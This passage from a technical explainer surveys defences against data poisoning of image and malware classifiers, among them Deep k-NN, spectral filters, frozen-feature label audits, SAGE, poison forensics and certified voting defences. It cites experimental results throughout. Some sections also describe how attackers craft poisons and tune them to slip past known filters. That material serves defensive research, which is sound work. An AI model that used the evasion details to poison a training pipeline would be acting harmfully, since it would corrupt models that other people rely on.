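### Distance from the rest of the class

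In the earlier example with two classes on a number line, the 20 poisons at −10 did the most damage, but they lay 22 standard deviations from the average of the genuine "+" examples. A filter that deletes any example more than three standard deviations from its class average should catch them.

However, the defender has to calculate the average and standard deviation from data that already contain the poisons. With 100 genuine examples around 1 and 20 poisons at −10, the average is −0.83 and the standard deviation is 4.1. The poisons are only 2.2 standard deviations from the average, so the filter keeps all of them. The median works better here because the poisons move it only from 1 to about 0.87. Statisticians call measures like this *robust* because a minority of extreme values can't move them far.

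Even if the filter used the true average, the attacker could get the 20 poisons past it by putting them at −0.5, exactly three standard deviations away. The filter would then stop the availability attack but not the targeted attack on the input at −0.1. An outlier filter limits how far each poison can move the boundary, which is a bigger problem for an attacker who needs to move it a long way.

For images, defenders usually measure distance in feature space. *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) tested a filter that deletes the images farthest from their class's average feature vector. The test used 16 sets of 50 feature-collision poisons, and each set had changed how the model classified its target when there was no defence. The filter found 395 of the 800 poisons and stopped half of the attacks. A one-class SVM, which draws a boundary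 around the bulk of each class, found only 168 poisons.

The distance filter did much better against the convex polytope attack, finding 509 of 510 poisons. That training set had only 50 images per class, and one class included five poisons. The filter deleted about 10% of each class, so the number of images it removed from the poisoned class matched the number of poisons. The two numbers were also about equal in the feature-collision test. A real defender wouldn't know how many poisons there were, so both results are probably optimistic.

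### Comparing each example with its neighbours

An attacker can alter a photograph of a parrot so that its feature vector is close to those of dogs. An annotator would still see a correctly labelled parrot, but a defender who inspects the feature vectors would find a point labelled "parrot" among points labelled "dog", as they would if a dog had been mislabelled. The alteration that makes the attack work can therefore help the defender detect it.

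Peri and colleagues' method, *Deep k-NN*, uses this clue:

1. Convert every training image into a feature vector.
2. For each image, find the $k$ other images with the closest feature vectors.
3. Find the most common label among those neighbours.
4. Delete the image if its own label is different.

The choice of $k$ matters because poisons for the same target lie close together and vote for one another's labels. If there are five poisons and $k$ is 4, all the neighbours of a poison may be other poisons. When $k$ is more than twice the number of poisons, they can't form a majority. The defender doesn't know how many poisons there are, but can choose a large $k$, within limits. Peri and colleagues recommend setting $k$ to one to two times the number of examples in a class. Accuracy fell sharply when $k$ was more than four times that number, because the defence then deleted too many clean images.

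With $k=5{,}000$, Deep k-NN found 799 of the 800 feature-collision poisons, deleted only 0.6% of the clean images and stopped every attack. Against the convex polytope attack, it found all 510 poisons and deleted 4.3% of the clean images.

The vote can fail when the target's class is small, because there may be too few genuine dogs to outvote the poisons. In tests with the convex polytope attack, Deep k-NN became less reliable when the target's class had less than 70% as many examples as the other classes. The problem was solved by repeating images in the smaller class until the sizes matched.

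An attacker can exploit the same weakness by adding many copies of the target with the wrong label. With 100 copies, the 20 nearest neighbours of each copy are all other copies with the same wrong label. Yang and colleagues' attack on malware detectors used up to 100 near-copies of each target, so a vote among 20 neighbours could easily miss them unless the defender deleted near-duplicates first.

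Peri and colleagues tested Deep k-NN under favourable conditions. They included only attacks that had succeeded, and they took the features from networks that had finished training on clean data before the poisons were added. They note that the method depends on poisons lying among the target's class and may not work as well against attacks without this property.

### Poisons that don't need to collide

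Gradient-matching poisons are designed to have the same effect on training as a mislabelled target. They don't need to share the target's features, so each one can stay close to images of its own class in feature space. A defence that compares each image's label with the labels of its nearest neighbours should therefore miss most of them.

The experiments in *SAGE* support this. Each training set contained 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, including 500 poisons. The table shows the average number of poisons Deep k-NN found across 20 training sets when the attacker could change each pixel by at most 8, 16 or 22 levels out of 255.

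| Attack | 8 levels | 16 levels | 22 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 34 | 85 | 115 |
| Bullseye polytope | 65 | 176 | 219 |
| Gradient matching | 19 | 39 | 56 |

Deep k-NN found only 4–11% of the gradient-matching poisons. It also missed most of the poisons from other attacks, including at least 77% of the feature-collision poisons, although Peri and colleagues had used it to find almost all of the feature-collision poisons in their own tests. The feature-collision attack was weak in these experiments, succeeding only 15–35% of the time without a defence, so many of its poisons may never have collided with the target in feature space. Peri and colleagues had set no firm limit on how much each pixel could change and had blended a faint copy of the target into every poison.

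A weak attack can't explain the results for bullseye polytope, which succeeded 95–100% of the time. Its poisons only have to surround the target, so each one can be some distance from it. If the features came from a network already trained on the poisons, training could also have moved the poisons back among their own class, as it did with Shafahi and colleagues' frog.

Deep k-NN found few gradient-matching poisons, yet the attack's success rate fell from 75–100% to 5–10% after the deletions. The attack may depend on a few conspicuous poisons, or the defended networks may have trained differently in some other way that weakened it. The accuracy figures suggest the second explanation. At the 16-level limit, Deep k-NN deleted about 225 images, or 0.5% of the training set, which should hardly affect accuracy, but clean accuracy fell from 94.9% to 90.1%. Deleting 225 images at random and retraining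 would have shown how much of the drop in attack success came from choosing the right images.

### Finding flipped labels without trusting them

Many defences look for poisons in the features of a model trained on the suspect data. This is a problem when the labels may be wrong, because training changes the features to fit the labels. If a network learns to classify certain dogs as "cats", it moves them towards the cats in feature space, so more of their neighbours are labelled "cat" too.

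Dey and Islam measured this effect by applying the same neighbour test to different sets of features. They used FLIP to change 1,500 CIFAR-10 labels, or 3%, in an attack intended to make a network classify dogs with a trigger as cats. The score for each image was the share of its 20 nearest neighbours with a different label:

$$d(i)=\frac{1}{20}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{N}(i)}\mathbf{1}[\tilde{y}_j\neq\tilde{y}_i]$$

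Here $\mathcal{N}(i)$ is the set of neighbours, and $\tilde{y}$ is the label in the dataset, which may be wrong. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the labels differ and 0 when they match.

They summarised the results with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen poison gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean example, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

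| Source of the features | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Network trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 |
| DINOv2, with its parameters frozen | 0.967 |
| Same type of network as in the first row, trained on clean labels | 0.995 |

DINOv2 is a public network that learned from images without labels. The comparison with clean labels isn't a usable defence, because a defender who had them wouldn't need to search for flips, but it helps explain the poor result in the first row. The same type of network produces excellent features for this test when it is trained on correct labels, so the wrong labels must have caused the poor result.

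### How much clean data each defence deletes

*Spectral* defences look for an unusual direction in feature space instead of a disagreement between labels. If a class contains a group of poisons that the network represents differently, the group stretches the class along one direction. A defender can find the direction $v$ in which the class varies most and score each example by

$$\big((\phi(x_i)-\mu)\cdot v\big)^2$$

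where $\mu$ is the average feature vector of the class. The original method, *spectral signatures*, deletes the examples with the highest scores. *SPECTRE* first makes robust estimates of the average and spread, so that the poisons have less influence on the calculation. A related method, *activation clustering*, splits each class into two groups and treats the smaller one as suspicious.

Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* that sanitization and filters of this kind work against many poisons with wrong labels or visible patches. Jha and colleagues, who designed FLIP, recommended SPECTRE against it, and Dey and Islam confirmed that SPECTRE nearly eliminates the attack on trucks. SPECTRE does this by deleting 20% of every class, because the defender doesn't know which class contains the poisons.

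Dey and Islam's own audit uses the frozen DINOv2 features. For each class, it averages the images' features, drops the 20% of images farthest from that average, and recalculates the average from the rest. An image gets a high score if it resembles another class's average more than its own. The table shows results after retraining, averaged over three runs.

| Attack | Defence | Images deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
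|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks as deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Trucks as deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Trucks as deer | Class-average audit | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dogs as cats | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dogs as cats | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dogs as cats | Class-average audit | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

The audit deleted only about 6% of the images and did better on every measure. After the audit, accuracy in the truck test was close to the 92.6% of a network trained on clean labels. In the dog test, a network trained on clean labels would also classify 6.1% of dogs with the trigger as cats, so the poisons caused about 18 points of the remaining 24.3%.

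Spectral signatures and activation clustering also deleted much more clean data. To find 90% of the flips in the truck test, each of the three older methods would have had to delete 8,555 to 11,145 clean images, compared with 69 for the audit. The comparison is partly unfair, because the older methods make most of their deletions in classes with few poisons. In the dog test, SPECTRE would be about as efficient as the audit if the defender somehow knew that the attacker was targeting cats.

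The older methods also need a network trained on the suspect data before they can score it, so the defender has to train twice. Running DINOv2 once over the dataset took about 8% as long as training the network.

Frozen features don't improve every method. When Dey and Islam used activation clustering on images labelled "cat", its AUROC was 0.903 with features from the poisoned network but 0.122 with DINOv2. The method looks for two separate groups within a class, without checking whether each image matches its label. Training on the poisoned labels creates those groups, but DINOv2 wasn't trained on those labels, so there is no reason to expect its features to separate the flipped dogs in this way. Frozen features therefore help only tests that compare an image with its label.

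### When a better detection score gives a worse model

AUROC describes the whole ranking of 50,000 images, but a defender deletes only those at the top. Most clean images are easy to recognise as clean, which can make AUROC high even if many clean images are ranked near the top. The class-average audit has an AUROC of 0.951, but a defender using it to remove 90% of the flipped dogs would delete 3,432 images, 2,082 of them clean.

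Another measure, AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve), is roughly the average share of real poisons among the deleted images as the defender works down the ranking. Random guessing would score 0.03 here. Dey and Islam compared five tests on the frozen features. For each test, they deleted 2,728 images and retrained the network. These are the results for dogs as cats.

| Test | AUROC | AUPRC | Attack success after retraining |
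|---|---|---|---|
| Share of neighbours with a different label | 0.967 | 0.35 | 53.6% |
| Similarity to neighbours with each label | 0.971 | 0.42 | 56.9% |
| Class averages | 0.951 | 0.67 | 23.0% |
| Class averages, trimmed | 0.951 | 0.73 | 25.7% |
| Confident Learning | 0.959 | 0.35 | 67.3% |

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2021) is a standard method for finding honest labelling mistakes from a model's predicted probabilities. It had a higher AUROC than either test based on class averages, but the attack succeeded more than twice as often after its deletions as after theirs. The same kind of reversal occurred in one of the other three pairs of classes.

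Dey and Islam conclude that a defender who relies on detection scores can choose the wrong test. Their evidence against AUROC is strong. AUPRC was a better guide because it correctly ranked the tests based on class averages higher, but it gave almost the same score to Confident Learning and the simple neighbour test, whose success rates differed by 14 points. The reversals between closely related tests are less convincing because the differences are only about three points, and the trimmed audit's results varied by a similar amount between training runs.

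How well the audit works also depends on which classes the attacker chooses. For each pair of classes, Dey and Islam counted the images that would pass the neighbour test if relabelled, because at least half of their neighbours already belonged to the new class. In the four pairs they attacked, 265 dogs could pass as cats, 82 cats as dogs, 72 cars as trucks, and no trucks as deer. After the audit, the attack succeeded about 24% of the time for the first three pairs and 0.2% of the time for trucks as deer. This fits the idea that an attacker needs ambiguous images to hide flips, but the evidence is limited because Dey and Islam tested only one of the 29 pairs, out of 90, that had a count of zero.

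The study used one dataset, one type of network, one working trigger and one budget. The images may also have favoured DINOv2. A simple nearest-neighbour vote on its features classifies 96.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so it represents these ten classes well. Dey and Islam didn't test medical scans or satellite images, where similar images might not lie so close together in DINOv2's features.

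### Starting from a few known poisons

A defender who has already found some poisons can search for others like them. The method SAGE, described in the paper of the same name, starts with 22 examples that an expert has checked: two clean images from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and two confirmed poisons. A network trained on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, converts every image into a feature vector $z$. SAGE then estimates the probability that image $i$ is a poison from its similarity to the checked examples:

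$$\hat{g}_i=\frac{\sum_{j}e^{\tau\,\text{sim}(z_i,z_j)}\,g_j}{\sum_{j}e^{\tau\,\text{sim}(z_i,z_j)}}$$

The sums run over the 22 checked examples, and $g_j$ is 1 for a poison and 0 for a clean image. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors, and a larger $\tau$ gives more weight to the closest examples. SAGE deletes the image if the result is at least 0.5. Twenty-two examples are too few to train a classifier, so SAGE compares images with them without adjusting any parameters.

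On average, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisons in every CIFAR-10 test in the Deep k-NN table, including those with gradient matching. It deleted 1.5–2.0% of the training set, and 35–51% of the deleted images were clean. Afterwards, no attack succeeded more than 5% of the time. Against gradient matching with the 16-level limit, another defence, EPIC, also reduced the attack's success rate to 5%, but it deleted about 20,000 images, compared with 897 for SAGE. The unexplained drop in accuracy affects all the gradient-matching results, so the number of poisons found is better evidence for SAGE than the fall in attack success.

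Poisons made for the same target probably share some trace of the attack, which would explain why two examples are enough to find hundreds of others that don't stand out among their neighbours. SAGE was less successful on TinyImageNet, where it found 126 of 250 poisons made with bullseye polytope, but the attack's success rate still fell from 30% to 10%.

The hard part may be finding the first two poisons. Poisons made up 1% of the training set, so an inspector would have to look at about 200 random images to find two. If inspectors recognise only one poison in seven, as the annotator study suggests, they would need to look at about 1,400. The examples assumed to be clean must also be clean, and the experiments didn't test what happens when one of them is a poison. *SAGE* acknowledges that an attacker could make the poisons less alike, though this would probably make each one less effective.

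### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

A defender with a trusted copy of the dataset can train one model on it and another on the suspect data, then look for inputs on which they disagree. Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, turn this idea into a statistical test. For each model and each possible label $y$, they calculate a p-value, which is low when input $x$ would fit that label unusually badly compared with known examples. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the p-values from the two models, the test calculates

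$$p_\cap(x)=\max_y\,\min\big(p_1(x,y),\,p_2(x,y)\big)$$

Suppose the clean model gives a photograph a p-value of 0.80 for "dog" and 0.02 for "parrot", while the suspect model gives 0.03 and 0.70. The lower p-value is 0.03 for "dog" and 0.02 for "parrot", and $p_\cap$ is the larger of these, 0.03. No label has a high p-value under both models. The test reports an attack if $p_\cap$ is below a threshold $\epsilon$, so it would report one here with $\epsilon = 0.15$.

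Esfandiari and colleagues prove that their test detects any effective attack. They define an attack as effective when the poisoned model finds only the attacker's label plausible and the clean model finds that label implausible. The two models then share no plausible label, which is the condition the test checks, so the guarantee follows almost directly from the definition. They also show that the probability of a false alarm should be at most $1-(1-\epsilon)^2$, or about 28% for a threshold of 0.15. This bound assumes that the two training sets are independent samples, but in their experiments one was an altered copy of the other.

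In practice there were far fewer false alarms. In an experiment with 100 pairs of networks, gradient-matching poisons made up 1.1% of the suspect data, and the attack succeeded 35% of the time. The test missed 9% of the attacks and gave false alarms for 3% of clean inputs.

These figures measure how well the test works on the attacker's targets and other new inputs, not on the poisons in the training set. The test can show that training on the suspect data changed an answer, but it doesn't identify which examples to delete. The defender would also have to run it on the target, which only the attacker knows in advance. The test is most useful when the defender has kept a clean copy of a dataset that somebody may have since tampered with.

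### Attackers who know the filter

An attacker who knows how a defender filters data can often design poisons to pass the filter. In the two-level problem, the filter is another limit on the poison sets $B$ the attacker may choose. Dey and Islam cite work in which Koh, Steinhardt and Liang broke sanitization defences with stronger attacks.

Dey and Islam also tested their own audit this way. They let the attacker calculate the score each flipped label would get and choose the most useful flips that scored below the defender's threshold. The trimmed class averages, which had given one of the safest models against the ordinary attack, found only 1.4% of the flips designed to avoid them. The simple neighbour test found 58.5% of the same flips. It was also harder to avoid, because the attacker could place only 5 flips below its threshold, against 579 for the class averages.

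Avoiding the audit made the attack much weaker. In the dog experiment, ordinary FLIP succeeded 95% of the time without a defence. The versions designed to avoid one of the audit's tests succeeded 14–24% of the time after the defender had deleted 5% of the data, and only four or five percentage points more often without any deletions. The filter therefore weakened the attack mainly by restricting which labels the attacker could flip. An attacker who could redesign the attack around the filter might do better, since this one could only choose which examples to relabel.

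Finding more flips didn't always help much either. When the flips were designed to evade the class-average test, that test found 28% of them and the neighbour test found 45%. After retraining, the attack's success rate differed by only about two percentage points between the two tests, which could be chance.

The table shows how the main attacks fare against the three basic checks. Figures come from the experiments above, and entries without figures are inferences from the attack's design.

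| Attack | Person checking labels | Distance from class average | Vote among neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few random label flips | Can see each wrong label, but can't distinguish it from an honest mistake | Should find flips between classes that look different | Should find most flips, if the features come from a network that hasn't trained on them |
| FLIP, dogs as cats | Can see most wrong labels, though some images are ambiguous | Reduces attack success from 95% to 24%, using frozen features | Finds 68% of flips, using frozen features |
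| Copies of the target with the wrong label | Can see the wrong label on any copy in the sample | Should find them if the classes look different | Misses them if the copies outnumber other neighbours |
| Extreme inputs that move a linear boundary | May notice that the input looks odd | Can miss them unless the average and spread are robust | Can miss them if they lie close together and $k$ is small |
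| Feature collision | Usually misses them | Finds 49% | Finds almost 100% in one study and 7–23% in another |
| Convex polytope | Usually misses them | Finds almost 100%, with a favourable cut-off | Finds 100% |
| Gradient matching | Usually misses them | Probably misses most | Finds 4–11% |
| Faint noise on every image | Usually misses it | Misses it, because the average contains the noise too | Misses it if neighbours carry similar noise |

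## What can a defender learn from the trained model, and what protects it if the poison is never found?

An attack that gets past the filters still has to change the trained model, which the developer can test before anyone uses it. Tests catch availability attacks more easily than targeted ones, because an availability attack causes errors on ordinary inputs. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, point out that a developer can notice an availability attack before deployment and adjust the training to counter it. They see no real way to notice an attack that leaves ordinary accuracy intact.

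### Testing accuracy

The basic test is to run the model on examples the attacker couldn't have touched. As with unlearnable examples, these have to come from a trusted source. If a model gets 95% of 10,000 test images right, chance alone moves that figure by about 0.2 percentage points. The 5.5 points that ResNet-18 lost to TGDA would therefore stand out if the developer knew what a clean model should score. A developer training on a new dataset for the first time may not know that.

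A targeted attack adds at most one error to the 500 or so that this model makes anyway. The developer would notice it only by checking that specific input. An antivirus company could keep a list of famous programs, such as the WannaCry ransomware, and refuse to release any detector that gets one of them wrong. An attacker who knew about the list would pick a different target.

Testing each class separately catches attacks that are hidden in the overall average. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so a 51-point loss on trucks would be obvious. Attacks on smaller groups within a class are harder to detect. Suppose an attacker targets one breed that makes up 2% of the dog images, and accuracy on that breed falls from 90% to 30%. Accuracy on all dogs falls by only 1.2 points, close to the variation expected by chance. A developer who tested the breed separately would see about 6 correct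 answers out of 20 instead of 18.

But the developer has to think of testing that breed. Testing 100 groups of 20 images each would also produce false alarms. Even if the true accuracy were 90% for every group, about one group in 100 would score 70% or less by chance. Low accuracy can also have innocent causes, such as too few training examples, so the developer needs an earlier model for comparison.

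### Rejecting examples that lower accuracy

Nelson and colleagues, who designed the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, also proposed a defence called *Reject On Negative Impact* (RONI). The defender measures how training on each new email affects the filter's accuracy, and leaves out emails that lower it a lot.

The earlier classifier with two classes on a number line illustrates which attacks this stops. Suppose the defender adds each new example to a trusted training set with only 10 examples per class, so that one example has a measurable effect. A poison at −10 raises the error rate from 2.3% to 8.0%, and the defender rejects it. A poison at −0.5 raises it only to 2.4%, so the defender keeps it. Yet 20 poisons at −0.5 among 100 genuine examples changed the answer for the target at −0.1.

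RONI therefore suits availability attacks that rely on a few very harmful examples. A dictionary email changes the scores of words in almost every message the defender might test, but a focused email mainly affects words in one message that hasn't arrived yet, so the defender has nothing to measure its effect on. Attackers can also plan for such defences. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) presents StingRay, a targeted attack designed to bypass existing defences, and reports that it was practical on four classification tasks.

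### Tracing one error back to its source

A targeted attack may be discovered only when it succeeds, for example when a detector misses a piece of malware. The developer then knows the target, which nobody could have known when filtering the data beforehand. In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) use the target to search the training data for the poison that caused the error.

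They first tried influence functions, which estimate the effect of one training example at a time. On a simple backdoor attack against CIFAR-10, fewer than 69% of the examples this method flagged were poisons, and it found fewer than 69% of the poisons. On ImageNet, the calculation hadn't finished after 15 days on four graphics processors. Shan and colleagues think that a single poison usually contributes too little to measure, so their own method tests groups:

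1. For each training example, calculate how the last layer's parameters would change if the network had to give every class the same probability for that example. Examples with similar gradients have similar effects on the model.
2. Divide the examples into two clusters according to these gradients.
3. For each cluster, fine-tune a copy of the model to "forget" it, by training the copy to give every class the same probability for the examples in the cluster and the labelled answers for all the others.
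4. Check the misclassified input. If the copy is at least as confident in the wrong answer as the original model was, treat the cluster as innocent and set it aside.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the remaining examples until no more clusters can be set aside.

Step 4 works because removing innocent examples makes the poisons a larger share of the rest. In tests with bullseye polytope on CIFAR-10, the original model's average loss under the wrong answer was 0.61, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 54% for that answer. Forgetting an innocent cluster lowered the loss to 0.39 (roughly 68%), while forgetting a cluster of poisons raised it to 8.81 (below 0.02%).

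The table compares this method with Deep k-NN, the neighbour vote from the previous section. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisons, and recall is the share of poisons that a method flags.

| Attack and data | Forensics: precision | Forensics: recall | Deep k-NN: precision | Deep k-NN: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullseye polytope, CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 96.8% | 36.1% | 74.3% |
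| Bullseye polytope, ImageNet | 99.3% | 97.4% | 57.9% | 79.6% |
| Gradient matching, CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 96.8% | 49.3% | 53.9% |
| Gradient matching, ImageNet | 99.1% | 97.9% | 53.5% | 47.2% |

A search took about 20 minutes on CIFAR-10 and a little over three hours on ImageNet. The poisons it missed seem to have had little effect on the attack. In a separate test with a backdoor triggered by a pair of glasses, deleting the missed poisons lowered the attack's success rate by 0.08 percentage points, while deleting the same number of randomly chosen poisons lowered it by 1.02.

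Attackers who tried to hide from the search weakened their own attacks. When Shan and colleagues made bullseye polytope poisons whose gradients looked more like those of ordinary images, the attack's success rate fell from 86% to 20%. The search's precision and recall stayed at about 95%.

The method works only if somebody notices the error and the developer has kept the training data. All the tests used single-target attacks or backdoors, so it's unclear how well the method would handle an availability attack, where different errors may come from different poisons. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) use forensics to identify malicious participants when training is spread across many participants' machines.

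### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Forensics can begin only after an attack has succeeded. A *certified defence* provides a guarantee in advance, by proving that a prediction can't change unless the attacker poisons more than a stated number of examples. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced a method, DPA, that works even if the poisons can have any content and any label:

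1. Assign each training example to one of $k$ parts, using a fixed calculation on the example itself. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by $k$ and use the remainder.
2. Train a separate model on each part, with all random choices fixed in advance.
3. Show a new input to all $k$ models and return the most common answer.
4. Use the size of the lead to calculate how many poisons the answer can withstand.

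Adding or removing one example affects only one part, and therefore at most one vote. If the developer instead cut a list of examples into equal blocks, inserting an example at the top would push others into different blocks and could change every model.

Suppose that 1,000 models vote on an input, with 620 votes for A, 300 for B and the rest for other answers. The attacker does best to turn votes for A into votes for B, and each such change reduces A's lead of 320 by two. After 159 changes, A still wins by 461 to 459. After 160, the vote is tied at 460, and the answer depends on the rule for breaking ties. In general, the number of changes that the answer is certain to withstand is

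$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{n_A-n_B-t}{2}\right\rfloor$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the votes for the winner and its closest rival, and $t$ is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 otherwise. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it amounts to removing one example and adding another, possibly in a different part.

The developer can calculate $r$ from data that already contain poisons. If the vote on the suspect data is 620 to 300 and no more than 159 of the 1,000 parts differ from their clean versions, training on clean data would have given the same answer. The guarantee covers only whether the answer would change, so it can also apply to an answer that would be wrong even with clean data.

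A defender needs a certificate for each input against a targeted attacker, who can aim every poisoned example at a single input. A guarantee that overall accuracy will stay above 95% doesn't protect a particular loan application, which could be among the other 5%. Levine and Feizi therefore report *certified accuracy*, the share of test inputs that the vote gets right and would still get right after a given number of changes to the training data, even if the attacker designs a new set of poisons for each input. Certified accuracy is also a lower bound on accuracy under an availability attack, because one set of poisons for all inputs can't do more damage than a separate set for each.

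The table gives the number of changes at which certified accuracy is still 50%. The lower rows show a version for attackers who can only flip labels. The traffic-sign dataset has 43 classes.

| Data | Attacker can | Parts | Clean accuracy | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Add or remove images | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | Add or remove images | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | Add or remove images | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
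| CIFAR-10 | Add or remove images | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| Traffic signs | Add or remove images | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| MNIST | Flip labels | 3,000 | 93.9% | 645 |
| CIFAR-10 | Flip labels | 50 | 90.9% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | Flip labels | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |
| Traffic signs | Flip labels | 400 | 95.8% | 176 |

On MNIST, each of the 3,000 models was trained on about 20 images and was right only half the time, but their combined vote was right 93% of the time because the wrong answers were spread over nine other digits. CIFAR-10 is much harder to learn from small parts of the training set. With 50 parts, clean accuracy was 70%, compared with about 94% for ordinary training in other studies. The predictions for half the test images could withstand only nine added training images, while gradient-matching attacks typically use 500.

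Using more parts doesn't solve this. A certificate can't exceed half the number of models, so large certificates need many models. Each model then has fewer images to learn from, and with 1,000 parts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was below 50%. But these certificates describe the worst case. The classification of an image with a certificate of nine might stay the same even after a real attack adds hundreds of poisons.

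Label flips are much easier to withstand because the images are trustworthy. Every model can use features learned without labels from all 50,000 images, and needs only the labels in its own part of the training data to connect those features to classes. The guarantee no longer holds if the attacker can also alter images, because those images could affect the features all the models share.

In one test with only the digits 1 and 7, every image that a specialised version classified correctly would still be classified correctly if an attacker flipped up to 5,952 of the 13,007 labels. When unlabelled images already fall into two clear groups, the labels may only be needed to identify which group is which, and an attacker has to corrupt nearly half of the labels to reverse that result.

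This agrees with the lethal dose conjecture. If a model needs $n$ examples to classify an input correctly, a developer with $N$ examples can train about $N/n$ models that are mostly right, so the number of poisons the vote can withstand grows in proportion to $N/n$. Wang and colleagues argue that, if their conjecture is true, no defence can outperform DPA by more than a constant factor, provided DPA uses the most efficient learner available. The most promising way to improve the CIFAR-10 certificates would then be to find models that learn from fewer images.

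Smaller improvements are possible without a better learner. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example to train several models. A poisoned example then reaches more models, but the attacker can't freely choose which ones, and some would have voted for B anyway. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning* (2023) notes that voting also protects against backdoors, as long as the trigger alone wouldn't fool models trained on clean data.

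### Adding noise to the labels

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier defence that gives a certificate for each input. The defence returns the answer that many models would give most often if each were trained after randomly flipping every training label with probability $q$. If the attacker has changed only a few labels, the random flips would often have produced the same sets of labels, so the attack can't change the vote much.

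With two classes, if a share $p$ of the models gives the winning answer, that answer can withstand at least

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\log\big(q/(1-q)\big)}\right\rfloor$$

label flips. With $p=99\%$ and $q=0.4$, the result is 19. With the same $p$ and $q=0.1$, it is zero. More noise makes each of the attacker's flips matter less, but it also makes a 99% majority harder to achieve.

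Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid training all these models by using a linear classifier fitted by least squares. Its score for a new input is a weighted sum of the training labels, so they can calculate a safe lower limit for $p$ directly. The input features come from a network trained without the suspect labels. Certifying a prediction then takes about as long as making an ordinary one.

They tested the method on the Dogfish dataset, which has 1,800 training images. Against an undefended classifier, a simple attack could change the answer for more than 99% of test images by flipping at most 23 training labels per test image. The smoothed classifier was certified to stay correct on 81.3% of test images under the same budget. A classifier that always answered "dog" would be immune to poisoning and would score 50%, so that is the baseline for certified accuracy on two-class problems.

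On CIFAR-10, smoothing had a certified accuracy of 50% at 175 flips, while the voting method with 1,000 parts had the same certified accuracy at 392. Smoothing also lowers clean accuracy, from 99.1% to 94.5% on the digits 1 and 7.

Later work has extended certificates to other models and attackers. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) describes work from 2025 and 2026 that certifies SVMs and graph neural networks (which classify items partly by the links between them) against poisoned data and flipped labels. That work uses the same theory of very wide networks as the neural tangent attacks, which lets a standard optimisation program search for the worst attack.

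Rose and Oprea's framework sets separate limits on how many training examples the attacker can change, how much each input and label can change, and how much the attacker can alter the test input. It trains models on random samples of the data with noise added to the inputs and labels, then calculates how much the permitted changes could affect the average prediction. DPA allows for poisons with any content, but a clean-label attacker may be able to change each pixel only slightly, so a certificate for this weaker attacker could be larger.

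### Training against simulated poisons

Certificates for realistic image datasets cover few poisons, so a developer may prefer a defence that has no guarantee but works better in practice. Geiping and colleagues adapted adversarial training to targeted poisoning. The developer doesn't know the real target, so the training program invents new ones for each small batch of images:

1. Put about three quarters of the images in one group and use the rest as pretend targets.
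2. Choose the most common label in the first group as the wrong answer for all the targets.
3. Alter the first group with five steps of gradient matching, so that training on it would push the targets towards that wrong answer.
4. Train the network on both groups, using the original labels.

When real poisons came close to the target in feature space, networks defended this way usually assigned them to the target's class, despite their labels. The networks treated these poisons much like mislabelled images of the target's class, so they still classified the target correctly.

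When the developer trained from scratch, the defence cut the success rate of gradient matching from 90% to 0%, and that of MetaPoison from 70% to 10%. The attackers knew about the defence and used it to train their own surrogate models. But each figure comes from only 20 attempts, and zero successes in 20 is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%.

Geiping and colleagues also compared several defences against bullseye polytope when the developer retrained only the last layer. The attacker poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, changing each pixel by up to 16 levels.

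| Defence | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 92.0% | 8 minutes |
| Spectral signatures | 0% | 92.1% | 9 minutes |
| Activation clustering | 0% | 91.3% | 7 minutes |
| Deep k-NN | 75% | 91.9% | 209 minutes |
| Ordinary adversarial training, 8 levels | 5% | 77.8% | 42 minutes |
| Training against simulated poisons | 10% | 88.6% | 40 minutes |
| Differential privacy, low noise | 100% | 92.7% | 8 minutes |
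| Differential privacy, high noise | 85% | 69.8% | 8 minutes |

Two filters did better than the new defence in this test, but the conditions favoured them. All 500 poisons clustered around one target, and the experimenters gave the filters the exact number of poisons. Training against simulated poisons protected the model much better than the filters did when the developer trained from scratch and the attacker used gradient matching.

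The method is a poor fit for availability attacks because the simulated poisons are designed to change particular predictions. Ordinary adversarial training is more suitable when noise covers every image, as the tests on unlearnable examples showed.

### Limiting what each example can do

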